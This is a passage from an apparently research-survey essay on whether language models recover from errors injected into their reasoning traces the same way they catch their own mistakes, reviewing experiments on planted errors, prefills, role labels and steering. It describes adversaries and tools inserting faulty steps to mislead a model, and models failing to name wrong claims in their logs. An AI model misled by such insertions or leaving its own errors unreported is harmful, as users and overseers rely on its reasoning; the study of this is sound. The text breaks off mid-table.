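# Resisting injected faulty reasoning and catching one's own errors: one skill or two?

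## What counts as an injected error and what counts as a model's own

When large language models solve problems in arithmetic, logic or programming, they now usually write out their working before they answer, and that working can contain a wrong step. The model may have made the error itself, or an experimenter may have edited the working, a faulty tool may have returned a bad number, or an adversary may have inserted the step to get a wrong answer. Li and Goyal (2025) note in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* that models increasingly work through text that mixes their own words with tool outputs, program results and retrieved documents. Researchers often take success against planted errors as a sign that a model can also catch its own mistakes, but this follows only if both tasks draw on the same ability.

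### One sequence of tokens

The small pieces are tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every point the model computes a probability for each possible next token given all the tokens so far, $p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$. The software draws one token from that distribution (sampling), adds it to the end, and runs the model again. Earlier tokens stay in place, so a wrong number in the third line of working is part of the input for the fourth. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports that in an initial training run, errors early in the working typically carried through to the end.

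A model's reasoning trace is the step-by-step text it writes before its final answer. A reasoning model is one trained to write long traces, usually by reinforcement learning on final answers. In this training, the model attempts a problem many times, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and an update makes the successful attempts more likely. The basic version doesn't grade individual steps, so a trace that makes an error, corrects it and reaches the right answer earns the same reward as one that never made an error.

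Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that software also converts a conversation's list of messages into a single sequence of tokens, often with special tokens that mark where each message begins and which role it belongs to. Each message is a turn, labeled with a role such as user or assistant (the model). A developer can also write the beginning of the model's turn, called a prefill, and leave the turn open so that the model has to continue from there. With reasoning models, a prefill in the ordinary reply closes the reasoning section before the model starts, whereas a prefill in the reasoning field leaves that section open.

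Suppose a model samples the line "240 + 168 = 398", and an experimenter types the same line at the same place in the same context. The model's probabilities for what comes next are the same in both cases, because the tokens are identical and the model has no separate record of which ones it sampled. Who wrote the line can therefore make a difference only through which wrong line it is and how well it fits what the model would have written. Fit has measurable effects. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that chat-trained models above the smallest sizes continue their own text with more confidence than other models' text, and that one of them could sometimes report a prefill when asked. Models without chat training showed no such gap.

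### One wrong step, four presentations

A school buys 17 boxes of 24 pencils and gives away 58 pencils. How many are left? The correct working is 24 × 10 = 240, 24 × 7 = 168, 240 + 168 = 408, and 408 − 58 = 350. If a slip in the addition gives 398 instead of 408, the final answer becomes 340.

That wrong line can reach the model in four ways, depending on its origin (who produced it) and its label (whose turn it appears in).

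| | Label: the model's own turn | Label: someone else's turn |
|---|---|---|
| **Origin: the model** (own error) | The model samples "240 + 168 = 398" while working and carries on | A program copies the model's faulty working into a user message and asks for a check |
| **Origin: someone else** (injected error) | An experimenter changes 408 to 398 in the trace and has the model continue | A user, a tool or a stored memory supplies working that contains "240 + 168 = 398" |

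When a model works alone, any error it makes is its own and appears in its own turn. Such errors are awkward to study because the researcher has to wait for one and then find it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, also points out that if the sample consists of errors the model made and left uncorrected, its correction rate in its own turn is zero by construction. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, came close to testing this case. They cut traces off just after the first wrong step and had a model continue, once with errors from a random generator and once with errors made by a sibling model. The sibling was trained from the same starting model on clean traces only, while the model under test had also trained on traces with planted errors.

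Studies of intrinsic self-correction, where a model revises its own answer with no outside feedback on whether it was right, often place the model's error in someone else's turn. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, collected models' wrong solutions and returned them in a message that introduced each with "Your previous solution". The critic prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) shows the model's answer under the heading "PROPOSED ANSWER" without saying who proposed it. Attribution can affect how a model judges the same text. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models rated their own earlier output more favourably than identical output attributed to another model. A model's self-revision rate is the share of its own wrong answers that it corrects on seeing them again.

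Researchers have run the most experiments on errors injected into the model's own turn. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) let each tested model write the first 100 tokens of a solution. A second model then moved a decimal point, swapped an operator or altered a phrase, and the tested model finished the solution. Silver and colleagues call these openings "on-policy", a term from reinforcement learning for text that the model generated. But the error came from the second model, and they acknowledge among their limitations that this may have made recovery artificially easy. They still conclude that models can "detect and recover from errors in their own reasoning chains".

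Tsui used both injected cells, placing the same wrong step in the model's turn and in the user's. The comparison yields the self-correction blind spot, the proportional drop in correction when the error sits in the model's turn:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{error in the user's turn})}$$

A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when an error is in the user's turn, and 20% when it is in the model's own, has a blind spot of 75%. The average over 14 non-reasoning models was 64.5%. Tsui limits the claim to "conversational role rather than authorship", and the same limit applies well beyond that benchmark, because most experiments on a model's "own" errors place an injected error in the model's turn. They may vary which role the error is attributed to, but not who produced it. Their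 results can show the effect of that attribution, but not how well the model would handle the steps it tends to get wrong by itself.

Some cases don't fit the table well. One of Tsui's three datasets contains natural errors made by language models other than the one being tested. Li and Goyal sampled their distracting passages from the tested model as it worked on a different question, so the passages are the model's own and may be entirely true, but they don't belong in the problem where they are inserted. Their measure is recoverability, the share of problems that a model still answers correctly after the insertion. For one version of the test, they used only a clean-solved subset, the problems that the models had answered correctly in all eight undisturbed attempts, so that a later failure suggests that the insertion caused it.

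Injecting errors is still useful because the experimenter knows where they are, whereas natural errors are hard to control. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) used planted errors to test human readers for this reason. Injection also let Tsui test whether a model that leaves an error uncorrected lacks the knowledge to fix it. If the model corrects the identical error in the user's turn, it has the knowledge.

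The evidence also depends on which models researchers can insert text into. Tsui tested mainly open models because most closed ones don't accept a prefill. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes tighter controls, under which developers receive reasoning blocks in encrypted form and, on the company's newest models, the service returns an error if the messages before a block have changed. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, each block also records which model produced it, so its origin is recorded outside the text.

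### Mistakes added to test faithfulness

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) is an early study that planted mistakes in traces for a different purpose, to test whether a trace reflects how the model really reaches its answer, a property called faithfulness. Lanham, Chen and colleagues took traces from a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice tasks and had another model rewrite one sentence to include a mistake. The assistant then continued from the altered sentence, and they recorded whether its final answer changed. In one problem, the mistake changed 24% to 20%. The assistant reached a result of 6%, which was not among the choices, and picked 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

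Lanham and colleagues saw a changed answer as encouraging because it meant the model was using its trace. A study of error correction would count the same change as a failure. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have caught the mistake or may never have needed the trace. On the easy half of a grade-school science test, planted mistakes seldom changed the answer, but the model scored 96% with or without a trace, so the unchanged answers are poor evidence that it checked its reasoning. Mistakes changed the answer far more often on algebra word problems, where the trace raised accuracy from 28% to 43%.

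Later work on faithfulness used the same method. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) studied how models recover from errors in their reasoning traces, and *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts individual steps to test whether those steps influence the answer.

### Recognition, localisation and repair

Getting the pencil problem right after the bad addition can involve three separate tasks. Recognition is noticing that something is wrong. Localisation is finding the line with 398. Repair is replacing 398 with 408 and redoing the subtraction.

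Li measured recognition and repair separately in three older chat models on grade-school word problems. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its own wrong solutions as wrong but corrected only 27% of them without hints. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% and corrected 29%. Li suggests that a model can reach the right answer by solving the problem again without noticing the mistake. The prompts may account for part of the contrast, since the recognition prompt referred to "this solution" and the repair prompt to "your previous solution". Either way, a correct final answer doesn't establish that the model recognised the error. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by checking whether the model announced a mistake immediately after the wrong step, and whether the step after that was right.

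Recognition scores also need to be paired with a measure of false alarms, in which a model treats a correct step as wrong. Li's rates cover only wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would score 100%. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) tracks both the share of wrong responses that models flag and the share of correct responses they leave alone. The second share collapsed over repeated rounds of self-checking, which put models at risk of changing correct answers to wrong ones.

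### Careless errors and chosen ones

Injected errors also differ in how they are chosen. For multiplication, Wu and colleagues used a generator that added or dropped a carry, changed one or two digits, or shifted the result by a small random amount. They tuned the mixture to resemble their models' mistakes, but chose at random which error went where. The 398 in the pencil problem is a careless error of this kind. An adversary would instead look for the wrong step that the target model is least likely to catch.

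$R(e)$ is the probability that a model still answers correctly after error $e$. Random injection estimates the average of $R(e)$ over the errors the generator produces. Security against an adversary depends on the lowest $R(e)$ among the errors the adversary could write, which can be very low even when the average is high.

A study can call its injected errors "adversarial" without measuring the worst case. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) divided seven alterations of a reasoning trace into benign (such as paraphrase), neutral (such as random characters) and adversarial. The adversarial alterations inserted a faulty step or a false mathematical statement from another model, or the opening of an unrelated trace. These insertions were meant to mislead, but the researchers did not search for the ones that would most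 harm each tested model's performance, so their figures are closer to an average than to a worst case.

A model's own errors are steps it gave a high enough probability to generate, so they are neither random nor hostile. The argument for treating them as a different problem from injected errors is based on this.

### Three views

On the first view, checking is one skill, so a model that can spot a bad step can do so regardless of who wrote it or where it appears. Silver and colleagues take this view when they treat recovery from planted errors as self-correction. If they are right, equally difficult errors should give similar results in all four cells of the table.

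Tsui's results support the view that there is one skill, but that the label determines whether a model uses it, so a model misses errors in its own turn that it would correct in a user's. If so, the gap should appear between the columns.

Wu and colleagues argue for the remaining view, that there are two problems. On this view, a model's own errors differ in kind from planted ones, and skill with planted errors may not carry over to them. This implies a gap between the rows even when the label stays the same.

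## The case that both are one checking skill

To get the pencil problem right after "240 + 168 = 398", a model has to redo the sum, use the new result instead of the one in the trace, and continue from 408. These steps are the same whoever wrote the line. Because the model has no record of which tokens it sampled, it has no direct way to handle its own errors differently from planted ones. If that is right, planted errors are a reasonable substitute for natural ones.

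Activation steering provides some evidence that the visible text is enough to prompt a correction. Researchers steer a model by adding a chosen vector to its activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token, while it writes. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines models that restart their answer after steering has pushed them off topic. Prefilled off-topic text also triggers the restart, so the model doesn't need to have produced the digression itself. However, drifting off topic is a different failing from getting a sum wrong.

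### Recovery from planted errors

Silver and colleagues ran their planted-error experiment on seven models, with LLaMA 3.1 405B planting the errors. They also had each model solve the problems undisturbed, and continue from openings that LLaMA had written as well as corrupted. These are the percentages of correct final answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems:

| Model | Undisturbed | Error in its own opening | Error in LLaMA's opening |
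|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 |
| R1 (671B) | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 |

Only QwQ and R1 were reasoning models. Because the other five sometimes recovered too, Silver and colleagues suggest that reasoning training amplifies an ability that models already have. But the ability was weak in most of them. Excluding R1, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 61.6 percentage points when the error was in their own opening.

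For six of the seven models, it made little difference who had written the rest of the opening. Each model's two scores were within 4.2 points of each other, which fits the one-skill view. QwQ did much worse with LLaMA's opening, apparently because it began its usual self-checking only when the text resembled its own style. But LLaMA wrote the error in both conditions, so the comparison can't show whether it matters who made the error.

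Silver and colleagues also distinguish explicit correction, where the model acknowledges the mistake, from implicit correction, where it just continues with the right value. In one problem, Qwen 2.5 72B continued from a line that gave each pail 3 liters of water instead of 5. It noted the correction in brackets and redid the multiplication. In another, the planted error changed 15 servings of ice cream per carton to 20, and Nemo 12B divided by 15 without comment. Silver and colleagues give examples of both kinds but don't count how often each occurs.

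An implicit correction is weaker evidence of checking, since Nemo may just have copied the 15 from the question. Most of the published examples have this weakness to some degree, because the planted error misquotes the question and the model can find it by rereading. Rereading would not reveal the slip in the pencil problem, because the question does not contain 408.

### Two kinds of reflection during pretraining

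Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, Shah, Rushton and colleagues (2025) tested 40 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of the open OLMo-2 models, at 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. They use "situational reflection" for a model examining reasoning from another source and "self-reflection" for a model examining its own.

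For the situational tests, the researchers used stronger models to introduce errors into correct solutions from six sets of problems in mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge. For GSM8K, DeepSeek-V3 turned each solution into a short program, altered a variable or a step, and turned the program back into prose. For the self-reflection tests, the researchers used the checkpoints' own wrong solutions. In both cases they added "Wait," after the faulty reasoning and let the model continue. A separate classifier judged whether the continuation explicitly acknowledged an error. They counted a right answer without such an acknowledgement as implicit reflection.

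| | Another source's errors | The model's own errors |
|---|---|---|
| Pairings of a checkpoint and a problem set with at least one correction | 231 of 240 | 154 of 240 |
| Average correlation between pretraining compute (log scale) and explicit acknowledgement | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Average correlation between pretraining compute (log scale) and correct answers | 0.76 | 0.36 |

Acknowledging errors therefore grew about equally steadily in both settings, but correcting them grew much less steadily when the errors were the model's own. On the trivia questions, the correlation for correcting the model's own errors was only 0.09.

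The gap comes partly from how the test was designed. To compare checkpoints on the same questions, Shah and colleagues kept only those that every checkpoint of a given size had answered wrongly, which removed any question that a model had learned to solve during training. That left 50 questions for the largest model on a cleaned-up version of GSM8K, compared with 8,223 planted errors. Shah and colleagues point out that the remaining questions are hard by design, so the weak growth is not strong evidence for two skills.

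The parallel growth in acknowledgement isn't strong evidence for one skill either. Most abilities improve with more pretraining, so even two unrelated ones would both correlate with compute. Shah and colleagues also used only workings that contained errors, so they couldn't count false alarms, and a checkpoint that had merely learned to express doubt after "Wait," would show the same rise.

### Steering reflection before reinforcement learning

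Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, looked for reflection in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a pretrained model, and in a version fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek's R1. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the pretrained model wrote a phrase such as "wait" or "recheck" in 0.6% of its solutions, while the fine-tuned model did so in almost all of its own. They then had the pretrained model continue the fine-tuned model's traces from just before such a phrase, and it wrote one 18.6% of the time.

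Zhu and colleagues conclude that the capacity for self-reflection was already present after pretraining. But their evidence depends on a list of keywords, and the style of the inserted traces alone may have prompted those keywords. The traces also only had to contain a point where the other model had paused, not necessarily an error.

Their steering experiment bears more directly on the one-skill view. They averaged the activations at tokens just before a reflection phrase and subtracted the average at matching tokens not followed by one. For the pretrained models, which rarely reflect unprompted, they collected these activations while the model read another model's reasoning. They then strengthened the resulting direction while the model solved problems by itself, and Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 44.8% to 56.8%.

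A direction that Zhu and colleagues found using someone else's reasoning improved the model's own work. Longer answers can't fully explain the improvement, because when the researchers forced the model to continue by adding "wait", its answers were even longer but accuracy reached only 46.0%. They didn't count how many errors the steered model corrected, though, so it may have made fewer in the first place.

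Chang, Lee and Wu (2025), in *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models*, steered two small models using Shah and colleagues' planted errors. Suppressing reflection was considerably easier than inducing it. They did not study self-reflection because planted errors allow more control, so their steering directions may or may not apply to a model's own mistakes.

### What the view predicts

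If both are one skill, models that are good at recovering from injected errors should also be good at catching their own. A simple correlation between the two scores would not settle this, because stronger models do better at both. Suppose each score has a correlation of 0.8 with general mathematical ability and the two have nothing else in common. They will still correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. To support the one-skill view, a correlation must remain after controlling for how well each model solves problems without injected errors.

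The one-skill view also predicts that one internal signal is used in both cases. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) links a graded confidence signal to error detection and self-correction, but the one-skill view requires that signal to respond to injected errors too. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues come closer to testing this in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). They planted arithmetic errors in the traces of four open reasoning models and selected cases where the trace stayed wrong but the final answer was right. They then compared the activations during those answers with the activations when the trace had been correct throughout. They call the average difference the critique vector.

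Adding this vector made the models about 5 percentage points better at finding mistakes in ProcessBench, a collection of solutions with labeled errors. In one model, Qwen3-4B, it also raised accuracy after planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%. If both are one skill, the vector should also help on ordinary problems, where any errors are the model's own. Phan and colleagues report that it does, based on tests of four models on four ordinary benchmarks. Of the 16 scores, seven rose, seven stayed the same and two fell. Subtracting the vector lowered 13 of them, although disturbing a model's activations may do harm by itself. These results give some support for a shared signal, but the effect on the models' own work is small.

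Another of their results points the other way. With a planted error, the three models distilled from R1 gave the right final answer on 55% to 78% of GSM8K problems even though the trace stayed wrong. On undisturbed problems, this silent recovery occurred at most 1.9% of the time. The contrast is smaller than these figures suggest, because most undisturbed traces have no error to recover from. The model with the 1.9% rate reached a wrong conclusion in 17.5% of its undisturbed traces and silently recovered from about one in nine of those.

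The difference is still large, but a defender of the one-skill view can reply that the two sets of problems aren't equally hard. Phan and colleagues planted errors in problems the models could mostly solve, whereas a model's own wrong traces come from problems it has just failed.

Finally, if both are one skill, practice on injected errors should help a model catch its own, and vice versa. Adversarial self-play, in which one copy of a model plants errors for another to find, can improve self-correction only if practice on injected errors does help a model catch its own.

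### A shared habit of writing "wait"

Much of this evidence relies on phrases like "wait". The main objection is that a model could write them after both kinds of error without detecting both in the same way, or when it has noticed no error. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of "wait". Earlier uses come before a jump in the model's confidence in its answer, while it is still reconsidering its approach. Later uses come when it is rechecking an answer it has already settled on.

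Models seem to pick up the word "wait" mostly from their training data. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 cases of reinforcement learning on pretrained models that didn't use the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of the 18 models still almost never wrote it. By contrast, 13 of 14 such models started using it after fine-tuning on reasoning traces.

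Training models on more reflection doesn't necessarily teach them to correct their errors. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that it mainly made their first answers more accurate. It also reports that models had similar accuracy whether reflection corrected a wrong answer in none, some or all of their training examples.

Chang and colleagues placed a single word after a flawed solution and let the model continue. Gemma3-4B got the right answer about 59% of the time after either "Wait" or "Furthermore", and 16% of the time after "Answer", which cut the working short. A word that prompts the model to keep working may help even if the word doesn't express doubt.

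The reply is that what a model does around the word still depends on whether there is an error. Kou and colleagues gave an OLMo-3 model correct openings and copies with one planted arithmetic error, and checked whether "wait" appeared within two sentences. Before reinforcement learning it followed 47.1% of the faulty openings and 19.9% of the correct ones. Afterwards the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. To separate sensitivity from a general readiness to write the word, they used a standard measure from signal detection theory:

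$$d' = z(\text{rate after errors}) - z(\text{rate after correct steps})$$

Here $z$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, and $d'$ is zero if "wait" appears equally often in both cases. After reinforcement learning, $d'$ rose from 0.77 to 1.29, so "wait" became a better sign of an error even though the model also wrote it more often.

Shah and colleagues provide a second reason not to focus on the word "wait". They supplied "Wait," themselves, and when the model went on to acknowledge a mistake, its accuracy matched that after the prompt "Wait, I made a mistake". When it didn't, its accuracy was about the same as with no added word. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues found that their reflection direction differed substantially from the model's internal representation of "wait".

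These results make it unlikely that reflection is only a verbal habit. They don't establish that models detect planted errors and their own errors in the same way, because Kou and colleagues' test and Shah and colleagues' comparison of prompts both used planted errors. Answering the objection directly would require running Kou and colleagues' test on steps the model itself got wrong.

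## The case that the skill depends on whose words the error appears to be

If the label decides whether a model checks its working, then continuing from "240 + 168 = 398" in its own turn is poor evidence that the model doesn't know how to correct the line. Changing the label or asking the model to look again should be enough to get the correction.

### The same error in two turns

Tsui's benchmark contains 2,047 errors in three sets. The first has 286 trivial questions with obviously wrong answers, such as 1 + 1 = 3. The second has 1,313 GSM8K solutions in which GPT-4.1 introduced a mistake. The third has 448 solutions to harder mathematics problems, with mistakes that other language models made naturally.

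Each error appears once in the user's turn and once in the model's, and another model judges whether the final answer is right.

On the GSM8K problems, Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when the error was in the user's turn, and 1.9% of the time when it was in its own. Its blind spot on that set is therefore 97.1%:

$$1 - \frac{0.019}{0.652} = 0.971$$

These are the average percentages of correct final answers for the 14 non-reasoning models:

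| | Trivial questions | GSM8K | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the user's turn | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |
| Error in the model's turn | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| Error in the model's turn, then "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |
| Error in the model's turn, then "However" | 89.7 | 60.2 | 43.8 |

The gap also appears in closed models and outside mathematics. The average blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Four open models averaged 62.8% on logic puzzles and tracking shuffled objects.

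But the blind spot, which averages 64.5%, varies widely between models. With a trivial error in its own turn, Llama 4 Scout answered correctly 97.6% of the time, while Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off did so 0.4% of the time. A model can also have a high blind spot when the difference in accuracy is small. On the harder problems, Llama 3.1 8B has a blind spot of 89%, but it corrected only 18.1% of the errors when they were in the user's turn, so lack of knowledge could explain most of its failures on those problems.

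The error's position in the conversation could also explain the gap. When the error is in the user's message, the model starts a new reply, and correcting a wrong sum is a natural way to start one. When the error is in the model's own turn, the model is partway through a reply or at a point where it could stop. Tsui acknowledges that this design can't separate the effect of role from that of position.

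### What brings the correction out

Adding the single word "Wait" after an error in the model's turn reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training, so the models must already have had much of the necessary knowledge. It is less clear that the word makes them look for an error. "However" also helped a great deal, as did "Furthermore" in Chang and colleagues' test. Every item in Tsui's benchmark also contains an error, so a model that rejected correct steps after "Wait" would not score any lower.

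Tsui traces the gap to what models see in training. In several widely used sets of example conversations for chat models, the typical response contains no word such as "wait", "but" or "however". In two sets of reasoning traces, the medians are 30 and 170 such words per example. Reasoning traces are much longer, which accounts for some of the difference, but people who write or choose model answers also tend to prefer polished ones with no mistakes to correct.

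To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, more than 98% of them about subjects other than mathematics. Its average blind spot fell by 76.0%. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in the model's turn and fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when it was in the user's turn. The fall also shrinks the blind spot, because the measure is a ratio, but most of the reduction comes from the rise. Since the traces taught almost no mathematics, the rise looks more like a change of habit than new knowledge.

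A steering experiment provides more direct evidence that the role matters inside the model. At the last token of each error, Tsui recorded the activations $h$ in both versions and averaged the difference:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{\text{model's turn}} - h_i^{\text{user's turn}}\right)$$

Subtracting a multiple of $d$ while the model processes an error in its own turn pushes its activations towards what they would be if the user had written the error, without changing the text. At the strongest setting, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 1.9% to 31.4%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 19.0% to 60.8%. Subtracting a random direction of the same size gave 2.8% and 19.2%. $d$ came from the GSM8K errors but also worked on the harder problems.

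Even with steering, both models were well below their accuracy when the errors were in the user's turn (65.2% for Llama and 89.5% for Qwen). "Wait" also seems to work differently, since it hardly moved the activations along $d$. A model can evidently start checking its work without first treating it as someone else's, so the label is only one of the things that can trigger a correction.

In reasoning models the blind spot is small and sometimes negative, meaning that they do slightly better when the error is in their own turn. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces solved 91.6% of the GSM8K problems with the error in its own turn and 88.9% with it in the user's. Qwen3-32B, which can run with or without reasoning, recovered from 4.5% of errors in its own turn with reasoning off and 89.4% with it on, averaged over the three sets. Adding "Wait" with reasoning off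 raised recovery to 79.3%. An exception is an 8-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces, which still had a blind spot of 49% on the trivial questions.

### A mathematical account of the gap

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a theory of both the blind spot and the effect of "Wait". They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's activations. A matrix $J_t$ describes how a disturbance passes from one step to the next, and the product of these matrices, $F_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} J_t$, describes its effect over the whole text. The spectral radius $\rho$ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of $F_T$. If it is below 1, disturbances die out when $F_T$ acts on them repeatedly. According to their theorems, a model has a blind spot exactly when $\rho \geq 1$, and a word like "Wait" restores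 correction when the relative size of its effect on the activations, $\kappa$, exceeds a threshold:

$$\kappa > \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

These two conditions conflict. Whenever $\rho \geq 1$, the threshold is zero or negative, so any word would restore correction. To account for "Wait", Petrova and Vejsiu set $\rho$ to 0.95, but under their theory there is no blind spot to remove at that value. In proving the threshold, they also derive the opposite inequality, $\kappa < (1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$, before asserting the one in the theorem.

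The measurements don't make the theory more convincing. Petrova and Vejsiu list blind spots of 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4% for four language models, but give the average without any intervention as 64.5%, which is Tsui's figure for 14 non-reasoning models. More fundamentally, they represent an error in the model's turn as a disturbance and an error in the user's turn as ordinary text, whereas Tsui inserts both as text. For now, the theory adds little to the experimental case.

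### Moving one claim to another role

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write their reasoning in marked thought blocks. They inserted a wrong claim, such as "5 × 16 = 96", as a new thought in the model's turn. The claim appeared only among the thoughts in the baseline, while in the other conditions an identical copy followed in a user message, a calculator's response or a system message tagged as memory. Every prompt ended with the same request to audit the reasoning and name any wrong result. Because the model answers a new request in every condition, the position of the turn can't explain differences between conditions.

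Chen and colleagues tested 12 pairings of nine models with arithmetic or one of two kinds of logic puzzle. In ten pairings, at least one new label significantly raised the rate at which the model named and rejected the claim, and the largest gain in each ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B never rejected a wrong claim that appeared only in its thoughts, but it rejected 86.7% of the arithmetic claims when a copy appeared as a memory and 93.3% of the claims in one kind of logic puzzle when a copy appeared in a user message. In the other two pairings, the models already rejected at least two-thirds of the claims in the baseline.

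Repeating a claim just before asking for an audit might draw attention to it whatever its label. Chen and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-72B on arithmetic by varying how the second copy appeared:

| Second copy of the wrong claim | Claims rejected (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7 |
| In the model's thoughts | 23.3 |
| In a system message with a nonsense tag | 30.0 |
| In plain brackets | 33.3 |
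| After the word "NOTE" | 36.7 |
| In a tag with no role | 40.0 |
| In a user message | 43.3 |
| In a calculator's response | 43.3 |
| In a system message tagged as memory | 70.0 |

Repeating the claim in the model's thoughts raised the rate by less than 7 points, so repetition alone explains little of the effect. Marking the claim off with brackets or a tag explains more. Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining 30 points, from 40.0% to 70.0%, to the role. But that last step also added the word "memory", and a system message with a nonsense tag did no better than plain brackets. For this model, then, much of the effect comes from presenting the claim as a stored record, and the system role alone may contribute nothing. The finding doesn't depend on the memory tag, though, because a user message, which needs no such word, raised the rate by 60 points or more in several other combinations.

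General warnings didn't work. When Chen and colleagues left each claim in Qwen's thoughts and warned the model that its previous thoughts might contain errors, it rejected only 3.3% of the claims, fewer than with the ordinary audit request.

They also ran the test in reverse, measuring how often the model would adopt a wrong claim as its answer to a problem it had solved correctly. On arithmetic, Qwen adopted the claim about 83% of the time when the claim appeared in its own thoughts. When the claim came from a user, a tool or a memory, the adoption rate was at most 3.3% across five settings. But an instruction to trust the memory without checking raised the rate to 70%.

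### Naming the error and getting the answer right

Chen and colleagues scored a response as a correction only if it explicitly identified the wrong claim, but the models often reached the right final answer without doing so. With the claim only in its thoughts, Qwen rejected 16.7% of the arithmetic claims but got the right final answer 76.7% of the time, and Llama rejected none but was right 70.0% of the time. None of the new labels changed final accuracy significantly in either model. When Llama's copy of the claim came from a calculator, Llama rejected 3.3% of the claims but answered 86.7% of the problems correctly. When the copy came from memory, it rejected 86.7% and answered 56.7% correctly.

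The models had often worked out the right value without mentioning the wrong one. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models lack "addressability", the ability to single out one of their own thoughts and reject it. Tsui, by contrast, scored final answers and found a large gap. The results most likely differ because every prompt in the role experiment asked the model to check, and nothing in Tsui's test did. Once a model is asked to check, the label seems to affect mainly whether it reports the error, which still matters to anyone who relies on an agent's log to find out what went wrong.

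It also makes the 83% adoption rate hard to interpret. In the main experiment, the same model reached the right answer 77% of the time when its thoughts contained a wrong claim and it was asked for an audit. The two tests differed in their instructions and choice of problems, and either difference could have a large effect.

Each combination had only 30 tasks, and Chen and colleagues kept only tasks on which the model had carried on for two turns without correcting the claim in its thoughts. Selecting for failure under one label makes the other labels look better, so the gains don't show how common the problem is in ordinary use. Chen and colleagues also didn't relabel any correct claims. Some of the models may reject any claim in a memory message just before an audit, and only a count of false alarms would show this.

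### A second look in a fresh session

If the apparent author of a text matters, a model should review its own work better in a new conversation, where the work arrives as someone else's text. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6. The model produced 30 pieces of work (code, technical documents and presentation scripts), and five errors were then planted in each. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of reported problems that matched a planted error with the share of planted errors found.

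A review in a new session that contained only the finished work scored 28.6%. A second review in the original session, with the first review still visible, scored 21.7%, a statistically significant difference. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which is not significantly worse than the new session. The first version of the study had reported a clear advantage for the new session over the single review as well. Song later excluded one run of the single review because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, and the advantage was no longer significant.

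The experiment therefore supports using a new session for a second review, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the label. A new session also removes the long history of instructions and drafts. The reviews in new sessions were in English, while those in the original session were in Korean, the language of the work. When the new session included the original instructions, the score was only 23.8%, even though the work was still presented as someone else's text. If the label were the main influence, that review should have scored higher than the single review in the original session.

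### Errors the models really made

The main objection to all three studies is that the tested model didn't make the errors itself. A model's own error may come from missing knowledge, which a new label can't supply.

Tsui addressed this with a smaller check on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The errors came from two existing collections, ProcessBench and RewardBench 2, and each model saw only errors that it had made itself. Tsui placed them in the user's turn and counted how often the model now reached the right answer:

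| Model | ProcessBench, mathematics | RewardBench 2, mathematics | RewardBench 2, facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 6.1% of 198 | not tested | not tested |
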